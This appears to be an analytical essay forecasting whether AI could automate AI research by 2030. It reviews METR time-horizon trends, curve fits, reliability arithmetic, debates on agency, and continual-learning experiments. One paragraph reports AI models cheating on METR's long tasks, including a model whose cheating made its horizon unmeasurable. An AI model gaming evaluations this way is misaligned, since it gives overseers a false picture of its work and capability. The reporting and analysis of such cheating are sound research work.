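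The horizons of the best models are especially uncertain because METR had few long tasks. In January, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. According to Todd, the longest task was 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of about 5.3 hours, with an interval from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. For Opus 4.6, less than three months later, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

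In mid-January, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March, this already looked much too conservative to Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), who nevertheless warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis in November, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, the human times for those tasks are too short,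 and the doubling time could be wrong too.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks far longer than any in the earlier set, and some more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update showed that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

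Extending the trend line beyond the measured tasks is riskier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for 1 September is 26.7 hours, 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI. The two figures do not measure the same thing, because real assignments are messier than benchmark tasks and some may be impossible for anyone. But forecasters should not assume that the larger figure applies to research inside a company.

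### Fitting a curve that levels off

Many technologies follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, grows fastest at its midpoint and then flattens towards a ceiling. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, so on this fit the fastest growth was already over.

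The curve fits the data closely, with a typical error of about five minutes, so its height at the bend can be estimated from the models released around that time. The ceiling of such a curve is twice that height. The leading models released just before and just after June 2025 had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the curve must level off between three and four hours. Opus 4.6 broke that ceiling in the same month the paper came out, since even the bottom of its interval is 5.3 hours.

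The curve fitted the data well but was very wrong because the fitting method minimised errors in minutes. An error of 20% is 36 minutes on a three-hour horizon but only about 0.4 seconds on GPT-2's horizon of about two seconds, so a handful of recent models determined the curve. METR's exponential fit minimises proportional errors, so the early models also affect the curve. When METR fitted its own S-curve, the bend was far in the future.

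Ge and colleagues also offer a model in which the horizon depends on the base model's ability multiplied by the gain from training it to reason. Each factor follows its own S-curve. The base model's curve bends in November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The model's forecasts are much the same as those of METR's exponential until about July 2026, and then they level off.

The evidence since July counts against this version, but not yet decisively. An S-curve can at most double after its bend, so the reasoning factor could still have doubled after June. If horizons double every four months, they grow about 2.4 times in the five months to November. That is only slightly more than the model allows, and the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the horizons. Another year of exponential growth would refute the model.

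Its underlying idea would still hold even then. Ge and colleagues prove that several S-curves multiplied together, each starting as the previous one flattens, can keep producing rapid growth until the last one starts to flatten. On this view, exponential growth comes from separate breakthroughs and continues only as long as new ones arrive. The earlier count of past changes gave a 39% chance of another advance like those of 2022 and 2024 within four years. Someone who believes that growth needs such an advance every couple of years should therefore put a substantial probability on a slowdown. Ge and colleagues present levelling off as a plausible alternative and don't claim to have established it.

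More data of the same kind would not have helped much in February, because the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about where it bends. A curve with a low ceiling looks nearly the same as one with a high ceiling until the lower one begins to flatten. Each doubling of the ceiling delays the bend by one doubling time. With horizons doubling every four months, a ceiling a thousand times higher delays the bend by about 40 months.

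A standard S-curve falls below a pure exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling reached so far. At 10% of the ceiling, the horizon is 10% below the exponential. That gap is too small to detect when the interval for a single model runs from less than half the estimate to more than five times it. At the bend, halfway to the ceiling, the gap is 50%, which might be detectable across several models, but by then only one doubling is left. So a straight line on METR's plot is weak evidence against a plateau two or three years away.

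### Whether the recent pace is temporary

Progress can slow without reaching a plateau. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, argues that the fast growth since 2024 came from expanding reinforcement learning. When this training used only a small share of a company's computing power, the company could increase it tenfold without spending much more in total. Once it takes up a large share, another tenfold increase greatly raises total spending. The post's best guess was therefore that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, perhaps returning to a doubling every seven months.

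The argument is sound but limited, and it led to a prediction with dates. According to Greenblatt's figures from August 2025, horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 135 days so far that year, while companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. If the expansion explained the whole difference, ending it would slow progress by about a third.

Outsiders have looked hardest for the slowdown at Anthropic, and so far they have not found it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities there, measured mainly by the company's index, have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR saw no strong diminishing returns. This is evidence against a slowdown in 2026, though it comes from one company and the forecast also covers 2027.

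Other temporary gains could be hiding the one the post describes. Todd suggests that Anthropic may have made an unusually large jump in training compute for Claude Mythos, which cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, and that it could not keep making such jumps. AI's own contribution to research could also have made up for weaker gains from reinforcement learning. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still thinks some of the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning making progress easier rather than from more research effort.

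Even if the pace falls back, the gains remain. According to the post, two years of doubling every three and a half months leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old rate.

### From a trend to a probability

To forecast from the trend, a forecaster has to choose the time horizon at which a system could take over AI research, but nobody knows what that horizon is. METR's earlier tasks are self-contained, while a researcher's year involves colleagues and changing aims. The dates below start from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and assume the trend continues. They count a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

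| Doubling time | 50% horizon of a working month | 50% horizon of a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

Uncertainty about the starting point matters less than the doubling time. With a 131-day doubling time, replacing the 12 hours with the top of its interval moves the dates about eleven months earlier, and using the bottom moves them about five months later. If growth slowed much as predicted in February, with horizons doubling every 131 days until the end of 2026 and every 196 days afterwards, they would reach a working year in August 2029 instead of September 2028. All these dates fall before the model question's deadline at the end of 2030. Missing the deadline would take a worse slowdown, a plateau, or a milestone that needs more than a one-year horizon.

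Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a system will reach a one-year horizon by early 2030, and a 50% chance that such a system could do a leading company's research without people. Multiplying these gives a starting probability of 40%, assuming no system with a shorter horizon could do that research. Better measurements of the trend can refine the 80% estimate, but the 50% estimate depends on whether long, automatically scored software tasks test the abilities that research requires.

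## Judging agency and reliability

The starting probability of 40% includes a guess that a system that can finish year-long software tasks half the time would have an even chance of being able to do a leading company's research. Sceptics who find that guess too generous often say that LLMs lack agency, the ability to pursue a goal through a long task while noticing and correcting their own mistakes. They also doubt LLMs' reliability, which is how often a system succeeds when it repeats the same kind of task. A system with every skill a job needs can still fail if it makes one mistake halfway through and builds on it.

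### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task with probability 0.99^100, which is 37%. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point per step more than doubles the chance of finishing the task.

The system could achieve this by making a tenth as many mistakes. It could also go on making them at the old rate but catch and repair nine out of ten. One step in 100 would still go wrong, but only one in 1,000 would leave a lasting error, so the system would again succeed 90% of the time. In general:

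chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − c))^n

Here e is the error rate per step, c is the share of errors that the system catches and repairs, and n is the number of steps.

For long tasks, error correction matters more than raw accuracy. In the formula, making a tenth as many mistakes has the same effect as catching nine in ten of them, but catching them is often much easier in practice. Halving the error rate might take a new generation of models, and it raises success on the 100-step task only from 37% to 61%. Catching an error may take no more than running the program and reading the error message. If the system caught 99% of its errors, it could do 1,000 steps with the same 90% chance of success. If it eventually caught all of them, mistakes would slow it down but never ruin a task, however long.

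Adding a check helps only if it catches errors that the other checks miss. Two checks that each catch 90% of errors will together catch 99% if their misses are independent. But a model rereading its own work may miss the same error every time, because the misunderstanding that caused it remains, and a second copy of the model may share that misunderstanding. A test that the program either passes or fails avoids this problem, provided that whoever wrote the test understood the task.

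In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that AI agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step, much as this arithmetic would suggest.

### What a constant failure rate would look like

The same reasoning can be applied to time horizons, which express the difficulty of a task as the time a person needs for it. Suppose a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake during every minute of a task, and that it succeeds on half of all tasks of length H. A task of length 2H is like two of those in a row, so the system succeeds on a quarter of them. At 3H it succeeds on an eighth. For a task of length t:

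success = 2^(−t/H)

Setting the left side to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of H × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32H. A system with a 50% horizon of ten hours should therefore have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours.

METR's estimates for 2026 models, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* copied from METR's data file in October, don't fit this model.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | 80% horizon METR estimated | Estimated 80% ÷ 50% |
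|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.2 hours | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.5 hours | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 1.8 hours | 0.9 hours | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

The intervals around these figures are wide enough that chance could explain the gap for any one model. But all four ratios are well below 0.32, as are those for two leading models from late 2025. These six results are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because METR gave all the models the same tasks.

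It would be natural to conclude that models lose their way as tasks get longer, but that would produce the opposite pattern. If the failure rate rose during a task, a system would do well on short tasks and then collapse, so its 80% and 50% horizons would be close together. A low ratio means that success falls slowly over a wide range of lengths. On METR's fitted curve, Opus 4.6 succeeds on 80% of 70-minute tasks, where a constant failure rate would give 93%. On 120-hour tasks the curve gives 20%, where a constant rate would give 0.1%. (METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the 20% is an extrapolation.)

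### Why the 80% horizon is so short

The main reason is probably that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 as an example. Of the tasks close to its 50% horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

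An invented example shows how such differences lower the ratio. Suppose a system's failure rate stays constant throughout each task, but its 50% horizon is one hour on half of the tasks and 40 hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is 3.9 hours and its 80% horizon is 42 minutes. The ratio is 0.18, in the middle of METR's range, even though the system's failure rate never rises as a task goes on.

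These differences also limit what a company can gain by trying again. If every attempt at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of six attempts would succeed 98% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, six attempts could succeed on at most about two thirds of the tasks, even if the company could always tell which attempt had worked. GPT-5 always failed the other third, more likely because it lacked a skill than because it occasionally slipped.

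Measurement errors widen the gap too. In its March note, METR explains that models sometimes fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve too flat. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The human times are also imprecise, and METR found that about 80% of single timings were within a factor of three of a task's true length. A rough correction for this noise gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. With other reasonable curves, and with or without the publicly available tasks, the corrected ratios ranged from about 0.17 to 0.23. METR warns against relying on the exact figures, but they suggest that noise explains why Opus 4.6 looked worse than the other models and doesn't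 explain why all of them fall short of 0.32.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons mostly makes the forecast date later. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates. If the 80% horizon stays at 0.18 times the 50% horizon and both double every 129 days, the 80% horizon will reach any given length about ten months after the 50% horizon does. A forecaster who thinks automated research requires 80% success on year-long tasks would then move the middle date in the earlier table from September 2028 to mid-2029, which is still before the model question's deadline.

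Requiring 99% reliability would cause a much longer delay. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. At a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon would be 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or a little over two years behind it. The flatter curves that METR finds imply an even longer delay.

AI research requires more reliability from an agent when failures are hard to notice. If an experiment crashes, the agent can run it again, but an unnoticed bug that makes a bad idea look good could waste months and a lot of computing power.

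Cheating is an especially bad kind of hidden failure. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours in early 2026 and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. In June, METR could not produce a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. This forecast should count cheating as failure, since a system that fakes an experiment has not done the research, though the 11-hour figure may understate what the model could have done without cheating.

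### Whether LLMs can stay on target

A forecaster could accept all these measurements and still doubt that LLMs have the kind of agency that research needs. *A Bear Case* (Thane Ruthenis, 2025) defines real agency as staying on target even when a task becomes much more complicated than anything learned in training.

Ruthenis thinks LLMs learn a huge stock of templates. Given a problem, an LLM finds the closest template and fills in the details, whereas a person can build a picture of the actual problem and keep correcting it until it fits. Both methods work on familiar problems. But a long project accumulates peculiarities, such as the quirks of one company's code or the reasons for a decision made last week, and the templates fit less and less well. In March 2025 Ruthenis saw this happening in software agents, which broke down once the code became complex enough, and in game-playing agents,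 which got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident. LLMs could also do one task and fail at a very similar one, even when any person who could do the first could do the second.

On this view, more training adds templates without teaching the general skill. Ruthenis expected each round of training to produce agents that could work for slightly longer, with the computing power needed rising steeply each time. Longer time horizons alone therefore don't refute the theory. Ruthenis also objected that METR's tasks were unrealistically clean, giving agents few chances to make the errors that are common in messy projects.

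Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project debated this with Ruthenis in early 2025. They agreed that the ability to track was staying on target over a long task, but Kokotajlo thought LLMs had been getting better at it for years, citing METR's measurements. He also expected training on many kinds of tasks to teach LLMs general skills, such as planning and noticing when they are stuck, that would carry over to new work.

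Kokotajlo offered an explanation for why Ruthenis saw no progress. Suppose that GPT-2 was four standard deviations below the average person at these skills, GPT-3 three, GPT-4 two, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, one. Anyone watching for an average person's ability would have seen four failures in a row despite steady improvement. Kokotajlo added that people don't stay on target indefinitely either, and that AI might speed up AI research fivefold without staying on target as well as people do.

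This is a good reason to distrust the impression that models "still can't do it". It doesn't show that they will be able to, since Ruthenis's theory also predicts a series of failures. Kokotajlo's case depends more on whether skills learned in training carry over to different work, and the evidence on that is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, though the horizons differed greatly. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program.

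Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It found no speed-up on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models worked on without external tools. However, it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results for comparison. This suggests that some agency carries over, but that models improve fastest at the work developers can most easily train them to do.

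### Very large tasks with cheap checks

Later evidence goes against Ruthenis's claim about software agents. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt looked at software engineering tasks that need no new ideas and are easy and cheap to check. He tentatively estimated that on 1 March, public models had a 50% horizon of between one month and several years on such tasks, if given good scaffolding and about as much money as a person would cost. That is roughly 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, compared with an earlier expectation of about four times, and Greenblatt thought a factor well above 100 was plausible.

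The estimate comes from demonstrations, not from timing people on the same work. In one, Claude worked almost entirely by itself to write a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Greenblatt also gave agents two projects that would each have taken 3 to 30 person-years. After an hour or two of written guidance and some later reminders, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. In one project, their program came close to beating a large commercial one in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and poor code.

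Greenblatt attributes this to the agents' ability to write a set of tests, run the program, fix whatever fails and repeat. A failed test often reveals a bad decision while there is still time to fix it. In the earlier formula, easy-to-run tests push c close to 1 without making the model any more accurate. Greenblatt thinks horizons on these tasks are already growing faster than exponentially, because each further doubling gets easier once a system recovers well enough from its mistakes. Easy checks also help developers train models on such tasks.

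The agents are still far from reliable. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on these tasks would be years to decades, but the 90% horizon would be closer to hours or days. If the failure rate were constant, a system with a one-year 50% horizon would have a 90% horizon of nearly two working months. Greenblatt notes that the 50% figure mostly reflects some tasks being harder for AI than others, as with GPT-5 on METR's tasks.

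These results are strong evidence against the idea that LLMs cannot sustain long projects. A year after *A Bear Case*, agents were doing months of work on large codebases. But Ruthenis also predicted that reinforcement learning would make LLMs reliable in certain fixed settings and would not carry over well to work that is hard to check. Greenblatt's results are compatible with that prediction, since the agents relied heavily on tests to stay on target.

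The agents' mistakes also fit this narrower claim. In Greenblatt's account for Redwood Research, the agents set poor priorities and tended to stop before trying any serious improvements. They often lost sight of the bigger picture and made mistakes that would have been obvious to someone who barely knew the project. Greenblatt thought that 15 minutes of human advice for each day of work would help a lot.

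The same set-up did much worse on an AI research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimised. It made about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. The agents spent most of their time on small adjustments and wasted a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish.

Most AI research is more like this task than like the software projects. Greenblatt counts some research work as easy to check, such as building simple internal tools and writing an efficient version of an exactly specified experiment. Most other research needs either expensive tests or good judgement. Models that did the easily checked work very well would therefore speed up a company's research moderately, until people became the bottleneck on the rest.

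Ruthenis made one exception to the forecast, saying that if LLMs "solved" mathematics, the other predictions might fail too. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis falls short of solving mathematics, but it makes the exception much harder to ignore. Ruthenis later argued that LLMs could automate formal mathematics without being generally intelligent, because they can consider far more at once than a person and draw on much broader knowledge, so they may not need new ideas. This argument is consistent with the theory, but it also makes further success in mathematics weaker evidence against it.

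Data from inside companies might settle the matter, but so far they conflict. In spring 2026, Greenblatt thought that horizons on randomly chosen tasks at AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap was not growing quickly. In November, Naam compared the same models on both kinds of work at an 80% success rate and found a 33-fold gap at OpenAI and a 41-fold gap at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied.

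The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolations. The gap's growth is a bigger problem for Kokotajlo's view, but it could be because people give better models harder assignments, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved.

### If agency stops improving

In a 2025 discussion of whether short forecasts make sense, one participant agreed with the AI researcher Cole Wyeth that LLMs were bad at agency. If they didn't get better at it as developers scaled them up, the participant wrote, they would be much less likely to overcome the remaining obstacles to superintelligence. The participant gave a 52% chance that they wouldn't.

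The 52% figure predates the 2026 results and now looks too pessimistic, but the conditional claim is sound and also applies to AI research. If agents keep losing track of the goal whenever they have no test to keep them on it, people will have to keep stepping in, and under the model question, AI research counts as automated only if it needs no human researchers.

Ruthenis has described how LLMs might still automate AI research without much agency. Much of this research produces a number, such as a benchmark score, so a company could run a great many agents, discard the ones that got stuck, and keep whatever raised the score. Ruthenis thinks this probably wouldn't be enough to automate the research. It would also be very expensive when a single experiment takes a lot of computing time.

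Ruthenis proposed a test to help tell whether agency is improving. A system with real agency should solve harder research problems as it spends longer on each, and the extra time should help more than running many copies at once. People should not have to supervise it much more as the problems grow. The table lists other observations that would distinguish the two views.

| What to watch | Agency is still improving if | Agency has stalled if |
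|---|---|---|
| Longer runs by a single agent | Harder problems keep yielding to more time, with little extra supervision | More time stops helping, and only more copies do |
| Work with no automatic score | Horizons grow about as fast as they do on coding tasks | Horizons barely grow, even on assignments of unchanged difficulty |
| Human help on tasks of a fixed length | People step in less often with each new model | People step in as often as before |
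| Tasks a model fails on every attempt | Their share shrinks, including among easy tasks | New models keep failing many of the same ones |

OpenAI's September figures provide a baseline for human help. People stepped in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that share fell to one in ten on similar tasks while staff checked the work as carefully as before, it would be strong evidence that agency was improving. Another jump in the horizon on easily checked coding tasks would be much less informative, because we would expect it under both Kokotajlo's view and the narrower version of Ruthenis's.

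The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate how much such evidence could matter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that agency will keep improving on work that is hard to check. The forecaster thinks a system with a one-year horizon has a 65% chance of being able to do a leading company's research without people if agency does keep improving, and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 15% = 50%, the same as the figure used earlier, so the starting probability is still 40%.

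Evidence that is twice as likely if agency is still improving as if it has stalled would raise the probability that it is still improving from 70% to 82%, and the overall forecast from 40% to 45%. Evidence that is three times as likely if agency has stalled would instead lower them to 44% and just under 30%. If the forecaster became certain that agency had stalled, the overall forecast would fall to 12%.

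## Judging whether continual learning is needed

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after release, without a new training run by the developer. An agent without it could stay on track through a year-long project and still start the next one having learned nothing from the first. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2026) describes the normal development cycle, in which developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it. Conversations with users after that don't change the model itself. People become good researchers mostly through experience, so many sceptics think LLMs will need continual learning before they can automate AI research.

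### Four places to keep a lesson

Suppose an agent discovers that one of its company's tests overrates models that write long answers. There are four places to keep this lesson.

| Where the lesson goes | How long it lasts | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current context | Until the session ends or software shortens the text | Memory, in proportion to the length of the text | Models use very long contexts less well |
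| Stored notes | Until somebody deletes them | Little storage, plus the effort of writing, finding and reading them | Notes leave things out, go out of date or turn up where they don't belong |
| Weights that change during use | Until later changes overwrite it | Computing power for every update | New lessons damage old skills |
| A new training run by the developer | Usually for the life of the new model | A great deal of computing power, and a delay of weeks or months | Lessons arrive late, and each round can damage skills from earlier ones |

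The agent can use the lesson immediately while it is in context, but the network has to store intermediate results for every token it has read. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) explains that these results soon take up more memory than the model's weights.

Notes take few resources and outlast the session, but the model has to recognise when they are relevant. In the LessWrong post *When Memories Get Good*, Claude ignored an irrelevant note about an apple, while Kimi K2.5 kept bringing it up.

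Changing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that it learns anything lasting. In-place TTT, for example, adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses persistence to distinguish continual learning from other adaptation. Extra reasoning may improve one answer, but it usually leaves the system unchanged.

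By this standard, notes that make an agent better at later jobs count as continual learning. The dispute is mostly about whether notes can ever be good enough or the weights have to change.

### Why changing the weights damages old skills

A network's skills share weights, so training that changes those weights to learn something new can make older skills much worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

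*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) measured continual learning by teaching a small model twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. The questions tested whether the model could use the facts, for example by working out that a Zorvathine container would melt if it held liquid nitrogen.

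In some runs, the training data just repeated each fact in two formats. After training on the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen. In other runs, which used 24 varied examples of each fact, it answered 46% correctly. The original model scored 91% when given the relevant fact in its prompt, though its answers were marked more leniently.

In a further test, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised retention of the first by about 38 percentage points, but how they taught the first fact made no clear difference. Even when a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact, it hadn't lost the fact entirely, since the sentence stating it typically kept 69% of the boost in likelihood that training had given it.

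So better training data could prevent much of the forgetting, and some of what the model still forgets may be recoverable. But even with the better data, the model got more than half of the questions wrong after twenty facts, and a research project requires learning far more than that.

Developers can limit forgetting by mixing old training data with the new, a method called replay. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which a little replay and a change to the learning rate kept forgetting close to negligible in models of up to 10 billion parameters. Replay is easier for a developer, who has the old data and time to test the result, than for an agent in the middle of a job.

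### Patel's argument from what companies train

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that AI companies buy training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, and pay experts to write questions and example answers. He argues that this preparation would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do, because they would pick up such skills when they needed them. If models can't soon learn this way, he argues, human-level AI is not close.

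Patel describes a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because each biology laboratory prepares its slides differently, every job contains many such small tasks, and nobody could afford to build a training programme for each. Human workers are valuable because they can learn from an explanation or from experience, and then generalise.

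The argument works better for office work in general than for AI research. Patel defines human-level AI as able to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, a standard close to TED-AI. But a company that wants to automate its own research needs to prepare a model for only one workplace, and the reward would justify a very expensive training programme.

Patel anticipates part of this reply, objecting that a company about to automate its best researchers wouldn't need to teach models to make PowerPoint slides. But it might do so anyway, because customers will pay for slides now and research needs funding. Spending on this kind of training is good evidence that companies don't expect models to learn like people within a few months, but much weaker evidence about 2030.

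Patel also found it implausible that AI researchers without a child's ability to learn could invent that ability. A commenter under Patel's post answered that they would only have to speed up ordinary research. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, AI that did nearly all the coding and helped to analyse experiments might compress the last 5 to 15 of those years into one to three. Patel expected companies to release an early form in 2026, but thought the human-level version might take another 5 to 10 years. (Patel's views had changed by November 2026.)

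### Whether context and notes are too weak

Byrnes has a more technical reason for thinking that the weights have to change. In the discussion under the March 2026 post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes imagines training an LLM on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

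The concepts depend on one another, so nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication. For each new token, the model has to make sense of the textbooks with a fixed number of layers, and later layers can't send anything back to earlier ones. It can write notes, but because its weights don't change, Byrnes thinks it will find the notes as unintelligible as the textbooks. A student's brain would change over weeks of studying the same books, and pages she couldn't understand at first would start to make sense.

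A commenter, Alex, replied that written tokens do carry results from the last layer back to the first. He or she argued that a model that had worked out what a matrix is could write an explanation suited to itself and build on it, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to do this well. Byrnes answered that the explanation is just one more textbook. Alex agreed that current models would fail the test, but thought later ones might pass.

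Nobody has run this experiment. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might provide indirect evidence. It would count heavily against Byrnes's view if mathematicians find that Claude invented new concepts for the proof and built on them without retraining, but not if the proof only combined existing concepts.

Alex also argued that automating AI research may not require learning anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics, which matters more for this forecast. In training, models already learn the well-developed concepts of statistics, machine learning and performance engineering, and many improvements to AI need few new concepts. Byrnes's argument is persuasive about learning an unfamiliar field from scratch, but an agent on a typical AI project would mostly learn new facts about familiar things.

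### What experiments have found

In tests of notes and long contexts, current agents learn from experience, but not very well. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels, and scores higher if it uses fewer queries. Halfway through, the labels and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

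To separate learning from ability, they also ran each system without any memory of earlier problems, and calculated:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The table shows some of their results.

| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
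| Keeps the full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Writes its own notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Keeps the full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Keeps the full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Stores and retrieves memories automatically (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Maintains a playbook of advice (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

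None of the memory products clearly beat keeping everything, so the agents' notes seem to have left out useful information or added misleading conclusions. The systems learned least in the task based on medical studies, where they apparently relied on misleading correlations, although experts had judged the underlying patterns learnable. This is worrying because AI research also involves drawing lessons from confusing results. But the sequences were short, developers have since released better models, and Asawa and colleagues did not test updating the models' weights.

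*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares learning through notes with learning through changes to the weights, using eight methods on the small model Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, the model learned tool use, then finance, then biology. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions, improved its finance results by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared during the biology stage. SDFT, which changes the weights while keeping the model close to its previous behaviour, was the only method that finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

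SDFT did badly when facts changed. When the researchers used it to train the model on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, the model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, handled the changes better, but the model's accuracy dropped when it had to predict share prices from company reports, because the feedback was noisy. An AI researcher has to acquire skills, replace outdated beliefs and learn from noisy results, and none of the eight methods did all three well.

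The most encouraging results for notes come from using them in research. MIT CSAIL's *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* (2026) describes Engram, in which a series of agents work on the same problem. Each agent stores its code and results in an archive and writes a digest explaining what it tried, what failed and why. The next agent starts with an empty context and reads the digest first.

One task was to find the cheapest way to copy data between cloud providers. In one run, the agents started with a conventional solution costing $772. The next agent tried a different mathematical formulation, which raised the cost to $1,104, and another made no progress. A fresh agent then read in the digest why they had tried this formulation, fixed it and reduced the cost to $644. A search that kept only the best-scoring solution would have dropped the idea after the first failure.

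Over ten runs, Engram averaged $662, compared with $706 for an earlier single-agent system and $626 for the best human design. With a stronger model, it averaged $622. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026), the technical paper on Engram, reports that removing the digest hurt performance more than removing the archive, although both effects were modest. So a written explanation can pass a half-finished idea from one agent to another. But a program scored every attempt, and the human solution dates from 2024, so the model's training data might have included a description of it.

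Researchers are also finding new ways to change weights. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team led by Jiajun Fan let a 27-billion-parameter model examine its own mistakes in mathematics and edit its weights directly. The model's accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. The edit weakened an internal pattern associated with running out of space before finishing an answer, so the improvement seems to have come more from correcting a bad habit than from learning anything new.

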